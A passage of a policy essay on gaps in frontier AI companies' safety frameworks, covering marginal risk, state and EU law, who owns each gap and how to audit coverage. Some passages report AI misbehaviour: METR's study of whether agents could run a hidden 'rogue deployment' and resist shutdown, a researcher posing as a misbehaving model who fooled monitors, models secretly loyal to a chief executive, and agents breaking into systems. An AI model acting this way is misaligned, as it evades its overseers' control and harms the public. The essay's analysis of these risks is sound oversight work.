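Suppose two companies offer models with equally weak safeguards, and either model would give a terrorist group the same dangerous help. The chance of a successful attack this year is 10% with that help and 1% without it. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses the other and the risk stays at 10%, so each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. But if both companies withdraw their models, the risk falls to 1%. Together, the models add nine percentage points of risk that neither company's report includes.

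Marginal risk is a much better measure when the dangers are independent. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of losing control of a system in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, which makes that developer's marginal risk about 1.8 percentage points. The five marginal risks add up to about 9.2 points, close to the total risk of 9.6%.

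Much of the danger from misuse resembles the first case, because an attacker who can't use one model may use another. Losing control of a system is closer to the second, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make anyone else's system safer. Google is therefore right not to list rivals' models among the factors in deciding whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model that can automate AI research. OpenAI can apply its clause to AI self-improvement as well as to weapons and hacking, but the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent most uses of the clause for self-improvement.

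That condition protects much less against misuse. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 20%. If attackers already get everything they need from the rival, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 25% without increasing the overall risk, and they would still be stronger than the rival's. If the rival later improved its safeguards, attackers could move to OpenAI. OpenAI would probably then restore its safeguards, but its framework does not require this.

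Models are rarely perfect substitutes for each other. Attackers can switch to a second model with weak safeguards when the first company closes their accounts. The second model may also be good at something the first does badly, which makes the two more dangerous together. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a well-behaved model could have a large marginal risk for this reason. A developer that assumes attackers will choose one model or the other can therefore underestimate the risk its own model adds.

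Developers could correct for the problem by also estimating what would happen if every company with a comparable model made the same choice. In the terrorism example, each company's estimate would then be nine percentage points. Another option is the *Shapley value*, a method economists use to divide a shared cost. It considers every order in which the members of a group could have joined and averages the amount each member adds. Whichever company releases its model first adds nine points and the other adds none, so each is responsible for an average of 4.5. The probabilities would still be rough guesses, but neither company could use the other's model to reduce its own share to zero.

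### Whether the clauses encourage a race to the bottom

Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can get the result they would all prefer. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant company adopts them.

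The argument holds in the terrorism example, where a company that withdrew its model alone would lose its customers and protect nobody. But it depends on the company being more careful than those that would overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself. It also applies mainly to long delays. OpenAI still released Astra in September after its two-week pause, so a short pause is possible in a competitive market, but this is little evidence of whether a company could survive a pause of a year.

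Critics worry that such clauses will cause a race to the bottom, in which each company uses its competitors' weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. GovAI raises this concern about Anthropic's change of policy, because many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker promises without the new reporting that came with them. It also warns that when a company can escape a burdensome commitment by showing that its marginal risk is small, it has an incentive to reach that conclusion. On balance, though, GovAI would rather a company openly admit what it can't do alone than make a promise it would break.

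Developers offer several protections against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the risk other developers have already created. This addresses the problem in the terrorism example, since each company would have to report the absolute risk of 10% as well as its added risk of zero. OpenAI promises to announce any reduction in its safeguards. Anthropic also requires approval from its board and the Trust, so the executives who want to release a model can't decide alone.

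These protections make a decision easier to criticise but don't prevent it. As GovAI notes, a report that calls a risk unacceptable and then justifies a release is unlikely to provoke the reaction that a pause would. A board also has commercial reasons to approve a release, so requiring the Trust's approval is probably more useful than requiring the board's, if the Trust is willing to refuse. Google's clause has the fewest protections. Google could easily improve it by promising to publish every decision that a rival's weak safeguards influenced.

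Each kind of clause also requires a different amount of evidence. OpenAI can consider reducing its safeguards if just one rival is careless. Anthropic has to match its competitors' stronger safeguards only if it has strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge. Anyone can find out that a rival's model answers dangerous questions by asking it some, but confirming that every rival has good internal monitoring and security requires access that competitors do not normally give one another.

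## Deciding who should be responsible for each gap

No developer can inspect its rivals' security or monitoring, so an outside party has to do it. Similarly, with many coverage gaps, the company that notices a danger may have no power over the people creating it, and a regulator with that power may not know about the danger. An auditor who finds a gap therefore needs a way to decide who should close it.

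### Four questions about each gap

The auditor should first describe the gap as one event that happens by one route. Nobody can be responsible for "biological weapons" as a whole, because the answer changes with the route. A developer can stop its own customers from asking how to make a pathogen, but not a stranger who has retrained a downloaded copy of its model. For each route, the auditor asks:

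1. Who can see the risk before it does harm? This is usually whoever holds the model, its training data or the records of its use.
2. Who can reduce the risk? Several people often can, at very different costs.
3. Who has authority over the people who must act? Authority here means the power to order a change and punish a refusal, so publishing good advice doesn't count.
4. Who pays if everyone ignores the risk?

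The last question helps predict whether anyone will act voluntarily. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $200 million a year, ten times the cost of the safeguard. But if the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would save money by doing without the safeguard, even if a court would hold it fully liable.

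Next, the auditor separates existing duties from proposed ones. If a law has passed but isn't yet in effect, the auditor lists its start date beside it. Illinois, for example, passed its law in 2026, but developers there don't need a framework until 2028.

Finally, the auditor names one body to lead, because when a gap is assigned to "industry and government together", usually nobody takes responsibility for it. If one body has the information and another has the authority, the one with the authority should lead, and the other should have to report to it. It is much easier for lawmakers to create a reporting duty than to create a new regulator. If nobody has the authority, the auditor should write "no owner".

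Ziosi and colleagues similarly match each open problem in risk management to the developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or outside evaluators best placed to solve it. They also separate problems that science hasn't solved from those where experts agree on the answer but companies haven't put it into practice. This distinction helps in assigning responsibility because a regulator can order a company to run a test that works, but if nobody knows how to test for a risk, researchers have to develop a test first.

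### Developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

Developers have the most information about their models because they hold the weights, the training data and the test results. They can also delay a release. But they have no authority over one another, and it is sometimes unclear who makes decisions within each company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

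Other parties take over a model once it leaves its developer. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that offer models or applications to the public) and users to secure the systems they control.

Making people responsible for what they control is sensible, but the proposal leaves two gaps. It concerns cybersecurity, so it would not require a deployer to check whether a retrained model could help someone make a pathogen. A company that only hosts models for download doesn't run them, so it isn't an inference provider under OpenAI's definition, even though it may be the only company able to remove a dangerous copy from public view.

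Smaller deployers may also be unable to carry out such duties. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't operate the most advanced cyber models themselves, so an OpenAI plan to get these models to defenders relies partly on security contractors. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the contractors. A duty placed on a small water utility could therefore end up with a contractor that no AI law mentions.

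### Industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum brings together competing developers, so it is a natural place to agree on shared tests or warn other companies about an attack. It can't make members follow its advice, and it has no authority over companies outside it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026). It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) says the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, work out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

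*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA to do business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules. But a developer could decline to join the new authority, and nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers it will have.

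The body's scope is another weakness. Li writes that the planners don't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. Under that plan, the body would at first leave out many of the models that outsiders can most easily alter. Some people in the industry also fear that its standards could keep smaller competitors out. Helping companies keep their existing promises also wouldn't cover a risk that none of them has promised to address.

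The three companies first asked for federal oversight. That plan stalled, and the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to Li. The planned authority is therefore partly a substitute for a regulator that the government chose not to create. It could still be useful for testing methods and accident reports, where the main obstacle is that every company does things differently.

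### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

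Under SB 53, a developer must address a risk that its framework omits only if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds and applies safeguards for such risks, so a developer can't ignore cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. For a risk outside the definition, such as mass manipulation, it only has to follow any commitments it wrote into its framework.

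The California Legislature states in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that the law aims to increase transparency, and adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

The answer is much the same in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk similarly, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what a framework must address, including safeguards, security, outside evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. The yearly outside audit the law requires checks whether a developer complies, not whether its list of risks is complete. The answer is very probably the same in New York, since its law closely resembles the other two.

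These laws do give officials information that the public lacks. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers must send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report critical incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. Californian developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

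Agencies that prepare for earthquakes and floods know a lot about responding to disasters, but they will need new staff to judge whether a model's safety tests were adequate. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The fines under the Illinois act are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold for the heavier duties takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Victims can't sue under the act, as Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* notes, although they may have claims under other laws.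 Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine.

### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it. The duty applies whether or not the provider's framework mentions the risk.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois.

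| Law | Must a developer address a risk its framework omits? | Maximum fine for a first violation | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Very probably the same as California | $1 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | $1 million | January 2027, with the framework duty from January 2028 |
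| EU AI Act | Yes, if the risk is systemic | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The AI Office could in principle ask a developer why it had never assessed the risk that its models would help someone seize power. But each company makes the first search for additional risks, and the office would have to show that an omitted risk met the Act's broad definition. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so much of the danger of military escalation falls outside its scope.

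Companies may nevertheless apply the European standard outside Europe. If OpenAI adds a risk to its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy EU regulators, Californian officials will also see the addition.

### Testing by the American and British governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress make such tests compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has enough staff and computing power. Under the proposal, CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

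A deadline stops a slow agency from holding up every new product, but it also makes safety depend heavily on the agency's budget. If each evaluation took two months and the agency could run two at a time, it could finish 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 models in a year, they could release eight of them without a finished evaluation once the deadline passed, and they would not be breaking any rule.

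OpenAI also wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Its list of risks includes cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, misalignment and AI that improves itself. The list leaves out manipulation and the seizure of power, so the proposal would improve oversight of familiar risks but do little about the rest. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI also supports many provisions of federal proposals from two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

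None of this is law, but the US government has already shown that it can stop a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts that in a June executive order, the administration asked developers for voluntary access to their models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework. The federal government therefore has more authority than any other candidate in the United States, but outsiders can't tell which risks it uses that authority to prevent.

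The UK AI Security Institute has technical skill, but it depends on developers for access and cannot order them to change or withdraw a model. In December 2026 it reported that GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. This outside confirmation is valuable, although both models were already on sale. The institute could be just as useful on risks that no framework lists, because it can study them without waiting for a developer to add them.

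### International proposals

Agreements between governments could reach developers that no single country controls, but so far they impose few duties. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

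Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU had made a similar call for international oversight in September. An auditor should record these calls as proposals, since none requires a developer to assess anything.

The most likely early result is an agreement on how to measure and report danger, which OpenAI also supports in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. A shared format for incident reports would help a country learn about a failure that began abroad. Formal international standards are slower. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standards bodies work by consensus and review their documents every few years. Anthropic, by comparison, revised its policy several times in 2026.

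### Who should write the rules

The best argument for industry rules is that developers understand their models and can change a rule within weeks. They could also agree on testing methods without waiting for legislatures in dozens of countries. But a company that writes its own rules decides what to leave out, and it has the least reason to include a risk that its own leaders might create. According to Stan, Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

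Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which companies must analyse their risks and whether the resulting arguments were good enough, while trying to spare smaller companies needless work. This would help coverage because a third party could ask about a risk that the developer had never listed. Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards bodies could fill this role in the short run through voluntary arrangements.

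Voluntary arrangements are least effective for the developers that most need checking, because those companies can refuse to take part. If a law required them to take part, the third party would in effect be a public regulator. The third party's independence is also hard to secure because so few people have the necessary expertise. *Trust but Verify* says that three of its contributors have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the Californian office that receives developers' risk assessments. These moves are not improper, but they show that the people checking developers may often be former colleagues of the people working for them.

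Supporters of public regulation want the government to set the standard itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies publish a common scale of hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as officials do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, argued that without rules a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

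The proposed hazard scale covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is close to the developers' own list, so public regulation based on it wouldn't necessarily close the gaps. A more serious objection is that a government able to decide who may use the best models could keep them for itself. The events of June 2026 suggest that a head of state's officials could be given secret control over which models reach the public, which is worrying if that leader might use AI to seize power.

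In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on societal resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI will be transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The argument for resilience is strong for coverage gaps because a defence can work even when nobody knows where the danger came from. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer whether the problem is an altered model, a conflict between two companies' AI agents or a faulty update.

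Resilience helps much less against harms that people can't recover from, such as a permanent loss of control over AI or a ruler whom nobody can remove. It also moves costs from the companies that create a risk to the hospitals and taxpayers that must prepare for it. And a single organization is rarely responsible for resilience.

On balance, European-style public regulation is the best basis for covering omitted risks, because it is the only arrangement here that legally requires developers to look for risks beyond their own lists. Industry bodies should develop the tests, since they know the models, and outside experts should judge the results. Governments should pay for resilience where no test or order would come in time. Courts and legislatures should supervise any power over releases.

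### Three gaps and their owners

**A modified open-weight model.** Suppose the small German company's laboratory assistant, described earlier, helps a user make a pathogen. Before releasing the original model, its developer can discover much of this risk by making a dangerous version itself, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI. It can also remove the risk almost completely by keeping the weights private. After the release, the German company knows what it changed, and the host can take down the file but not the copies people have already downloaded.

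The AI Office has authority over the original developer if it offers the model in Europe. It has little authority over the German company, because modest fine-tuning would not make the company a provider with its own duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 likewise focuses on the development of frontier models. The original developer should therefore be responsible before release and should repeat its tests on the published weights. Hosts should be required to remove copies that a public authority has identified as dangerous. After release, no single body has both full information about the copies and authority over the people running them.

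**Agents from two developers.** When two electricity companies' agents overload the same power lines, as in the earlier example, each developer can examine its own agent, and each company can see its own instructions and records. Only someone with both companies' records can see how the failure happened. The AI Office can question each developer about its model, but no AI law clearly requires anyone to test the two agents together.

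The energy regulator is best placed to take responsibility for this gap, because it already has authority over both electricity companies. It could require a joint test before the companies connect the agents to the grid, and require their contracts to guarantee it access to the developers' records. It would need outside technical help, and competition law may make developers nervous about working together. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty that would let developers share test methods and lessons from incidents.

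Two industry efforts would help. *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*, in Mexico Business News, describes the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up to develop open technical standards for agents. *Collective cyberdefense*, an open letter published by OpenAI, asks AI companies to make agents' identities traceable. Traceable identities might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents had broken into its systems, although an agent that steals passwords may also hide its identity. No sector regulator is in charge of the open internet, and nobody is responsible for this gap there.

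**Seizure of power.** In the scenario where an army buys models that are secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive, the developer's engineers and security staff are most likely to notice the loyalty. The board can restrict the chief executive's access, and the army can test the models, but they may not know what to look for.

The AI laws offer little help. A coup directed by a general would probably fall outside the part of California's definition that covers unsupervised attacks. Another part covers models that evade their developer's control, but a company could argue that a model obeying its chief executive has not done so. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. But much of that protection depends on the same definition, so an engineer couldn't be sure that it covered a report of secret loyalty. Criminal law forbids coups,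 but it is not much use after one succeeds.

A public regulator with examiners inside the company would be well suited to handling this version of the risk, but not if the plotter were the president, because the examiners would work for the president's government. In that case, a legislature needs its own technical office with access to both the developers and the military. The US Congress already has the Government Accountability Office to audit the executive, which shows that the arrangement can work for ordinary spending. A legislature loyal to the president might still decide not to investigate, so the courts and more than one party should be able to start an inquiry.

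| | Modified open-weight model | Agents from two developers | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Original developer before release, modifier afterwards | Each company sees only its own part | Engineers and security staff |
| Who can reduce it | Original developer, then modifier and host | Both developers and the companies using the agents | Board, military buyers and legislature |
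| Who has authority | AI Office over the developer, almost nobody over a small modifier | Energy regulator over the electricity companies, nobody on the open internet | Board over its executives, courts and legislature over the government |
| Who pays if everyone ignores it | Victims of the attack | Households and businesses without power | Everyone outside the ruling group |
| Legal duty now | EU developers must assess systemic risks from use | No clear duty to test the pair | No clear duty under the AI laws to look for hidden loyalties |
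| Proposed duty | Hosted services, deployers and users secure what they control | Traceable agents and shared lessons from incidents | Controls on insiders, including the chief executive |
| Best owner | Original developer, supervised by the AI Office | Sector regulator where there is one | Regulator for companies, legislature's technical office for governments |
| **Does one body have both information and authority?** | **Partly before release, none afterwards** | **None** | **None** |

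## Auditing coverage across the whole industry

Someone has to find a gap in coverage before anyone can take charge of it. The outside reviews published so far would rarely find one, because they mostly examine how well a company manages the risks it has already listed.

### Compliance, adequacy and coverage

Outside auditors can check whether a developer followed its own framework (compliance), whether its safeguards would work (adequacy), or whether all the frameworks together leave out a catastrophic risk (coverage). Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and always does. It has complied fully, but its safeguards are inadequate if its filter misses half of the dangerous requests. If no developer's framework has a threshold for military escalation, the industry also has a coverage gap, which would remain even if the filter caught every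 dangerous request.

A developer can also misapply its own framework while the risk from its models remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which would mean the company had misjudged its own trigger. Neither finding covers risks that Anthropic's policy leaves out.

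### What outside reviews check now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of the documents themselves. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider".

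Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to reach. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative because it consists entirely of commitments that at least one AI company has already made.

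Some of the criteria concern coverage. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left risks out, and no company scored above 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk. But each score applies to one company, and identifying risks counts for only a quarter of the total.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators, including whistleblower protection, results on safety benchmarks and military use. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, most of it public, and on survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

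The two ratings sometimes conflict. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute graded Google DeepMind well above Meta. Both results can be right, because Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments and the institute also looked at conduct.

METR has done the most extensive auditing inside the companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious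 effort to shut it down.

A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes, as they do to a model's reasoning.

This pilot is the best existing model for an audit of the whole industry. METR put the same questions to four competitors and assessed each company as a whole, rather than one model on its release day. METR (2025) had already set out a plan to combine such assessments into public reports on the industry. But the plan concerns loss of control, so of the twelve risks on the checklist, it mainly addresses escape from human control and sabotage.

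METR's other work usually examines one company at a time. Its *Updates* lists eight reviews, model evaluations and tests of monitoring from January to early November 2026, six on Anthropic and two on OpenAI. In one of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

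Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document under review, does claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient". This claim is about coverage, but only of the ways misaligned models could cause harm, not of other catastrophes.

Compliance reviews are even narrower. Anthropic's policy has provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. The yearly audits due in Illinois from 2028 will also check only compliance. They will still be valuable, because outsiders now mostly have to rely on a developer's own claim that it kept its promises.

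| Review | Companies | Main question | What it contributes on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Adequacy of written commitments | Whether each company explains what it leaves out |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Adequacy of commitments and conduct | Whether each company searches for risks methodically |
| METR's pilot | 4 | Adequacy of real safeguards | A comparison of one kind of risk across companies |
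| Jurkovic and colleagues | 1 | Adequacy of one risk assessment | Little beyond the risk under review |
| Anthropic's procedural review | 1 | Compliance | None |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Large developers | Compliance | None |

### Running a coverage audit

The auditor should choose developers by what their models can do, whether or not they have published a framework. Stelling and colleagues included only companies with frameworks, which makes sense for scoring documents but left out Alibaba, DeepSeek and six companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit and not published one. The Future of Life Institute chose mainly from a public ranking of models and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. The two lists together contain 16 companies. Adding Moonshot and Thinking Machines, which both publish the weights of capable models, gives a reasonable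 starting list of 18. The auditor can drop a company whose best model is too weak to matter for any of the twelve risks, as long as it explains how it decided.

Next, the auditor picks a date and saves every relevant document in force on that day. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic replaced it just after they finished, so their 34% score describes a policy that no longer applies. They also left out Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which a coverage audit has to include.

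Two people then independently grade every framework, using the five grades from Full to Excluded and copying out the clause that supports each grade. They consider four routes to each risk: one unmodified model, an altered copy, several abilities used together, and systems from several developers. Twelve risks and four routes make 48 grades per developer, or 864 for 18 developers. If each grade takes ten minutes, the two people need 288 hours in total, which is less than four working weeks each and costs about $58,000 at $200 an hour. Ten minutes may be too low an estimate for a badly written framework, but this part of the audit would be cheap even at three times the price.

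Developers should get a short period, perhaps two weeks, to point out clauses the coders missed. Practices that developers have not written into a framework should be noted beside the grade without changing it. METR handled corrections well after reviewing Anthropic's February report. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review, kept the original available and explained how the two reviews differed.

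The auditor also needs scenarios, because documents will not show what happens when two companies have to act together. It can give every developer the same scenario in separate interviews and ask who would do what, and how fast. Suppose one company finds that a customer is planning to attack water utilities with code written by another company's model. The first company takes three days to decide whether to warn its rival, and the rival takes two days to find and close the account. The attacker has had five days to act, even though both companies may have met their internal targets. The interviews might also reveal that each company expects the other to call the police. At least one scenario should involve an open-weight model, since its developer may have no account to close.

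The auditor publishes one list of the risks that no framework fully covers and another of the capable developers that each leave out a risk their competitors cover. Each entry has a proposed owner or is marked "no owner". Attackers gain little new information from a published omission in a public framework, but it might help them to know which company took longest to respond in a scenario. The auditor should therefore give those results to the companies first and publish them after a fixed delay.

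When a framework changes, the two coders need to regrade only that developer, which takes them 16 hours combined. Regrading Anthropic's first five versions of 2026 would have taken 80 hours. The coders should also repeat the whole audit every year, since a new developer can appear, or an old risk can become more serious, without anyone amending a framework. A one-time audit would also keep crediting developers for promises they have since weakened or dropped. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done this with pledges to pause unilaterally.

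### How far two coders agree

If two careful people often grade the same text differently, the grades reflect the graders more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each part and two others review the scores, and they published their reasoning with quotations, so readers can check any score they doubt. But because the reviewers started from existing scores, nobody knows how often people scoring independently would have disagreed.

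Suppose two coders separately sort 100 cells into "covered" and "not covered", and agree on 85. Some of that agreement is luck. If each calls about half of the cells covered, they would agree on about 50 by chance, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. A value of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Researchers often consider values above about 0.6 good, though that is only a convention.

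The same 85 agreements give a much lower kappa if each coder marks only about one cell in ten as covered. The coders would then agree on about 82 cells by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. This will happen in a coverage audit, since hardly anyone covers risks such as military escalation. The coders could agree that nearly everything is missing and still disagree about most of the cells that at least one of them thinks are covered. The auditor should publish the full table of grades along with kappa.

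With all five grades, a disagreement between Full and Absent is much more serious than one between Tracked only and Named only. Weighted kappa can account for this, but it requires grades ordered from best to worst, and Excluded has no place in that order. The simplest solution is to calculate weighted kappa for the other four grades and list disagreements about Excluded separately.

The pattern of disagreement is often more useful than the kappa. If 12 of the 15 disputed cells concern sabotage, the coders probably need a clearer definition of sabotage. They can discuss these cells and settle on a grade, but the auditor should publish the kappa from before the discussion, because discussion can produce agreement even when the definition is unclear. Grades can also be wrong when agreement is high, since both coders might mistake an impressive heading for a threshold.

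### How an average can hide a gap

High average coverage across the industry can hide a serious gap. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and an auditor checks whether each developer covers four risks. The only gap is that one developer has no threshold for biological weapons. Average coverage is then 95%, because 19 of the 20 combinations of developer and risk are covered. If the average is weighted by customers and that developer has 1% of them, it rises to 99.75%. But a person who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model, and will choose that developer's.

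The 54% that Stelling and colleagues calculated from the best provisions has the same limitation when used to judge coverage. It is a good target for any single company, but it is the score of an imaginary developer that combines the strengths of twelve. Attackers will look for a real developer with a weakness they can exploit.

An average is also misleading for risks that do not depend on an attacker's choice. Suppose a developer with good safeguards has a 0.5% chance of losing control of a system each year, and one without them has a 5% chance. If all five developers have good safeguards, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. If one of the five lacks them, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.95, or about 6.9%. The chance that at least one developer loses control nearly triples when the share of developers covering the risk falls from 100% to 80%.

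The auditor should therefore state how many capable developers fail to cover each risk, and name them, instead of giving the industry an overall score.

### Seeing confidential evidence

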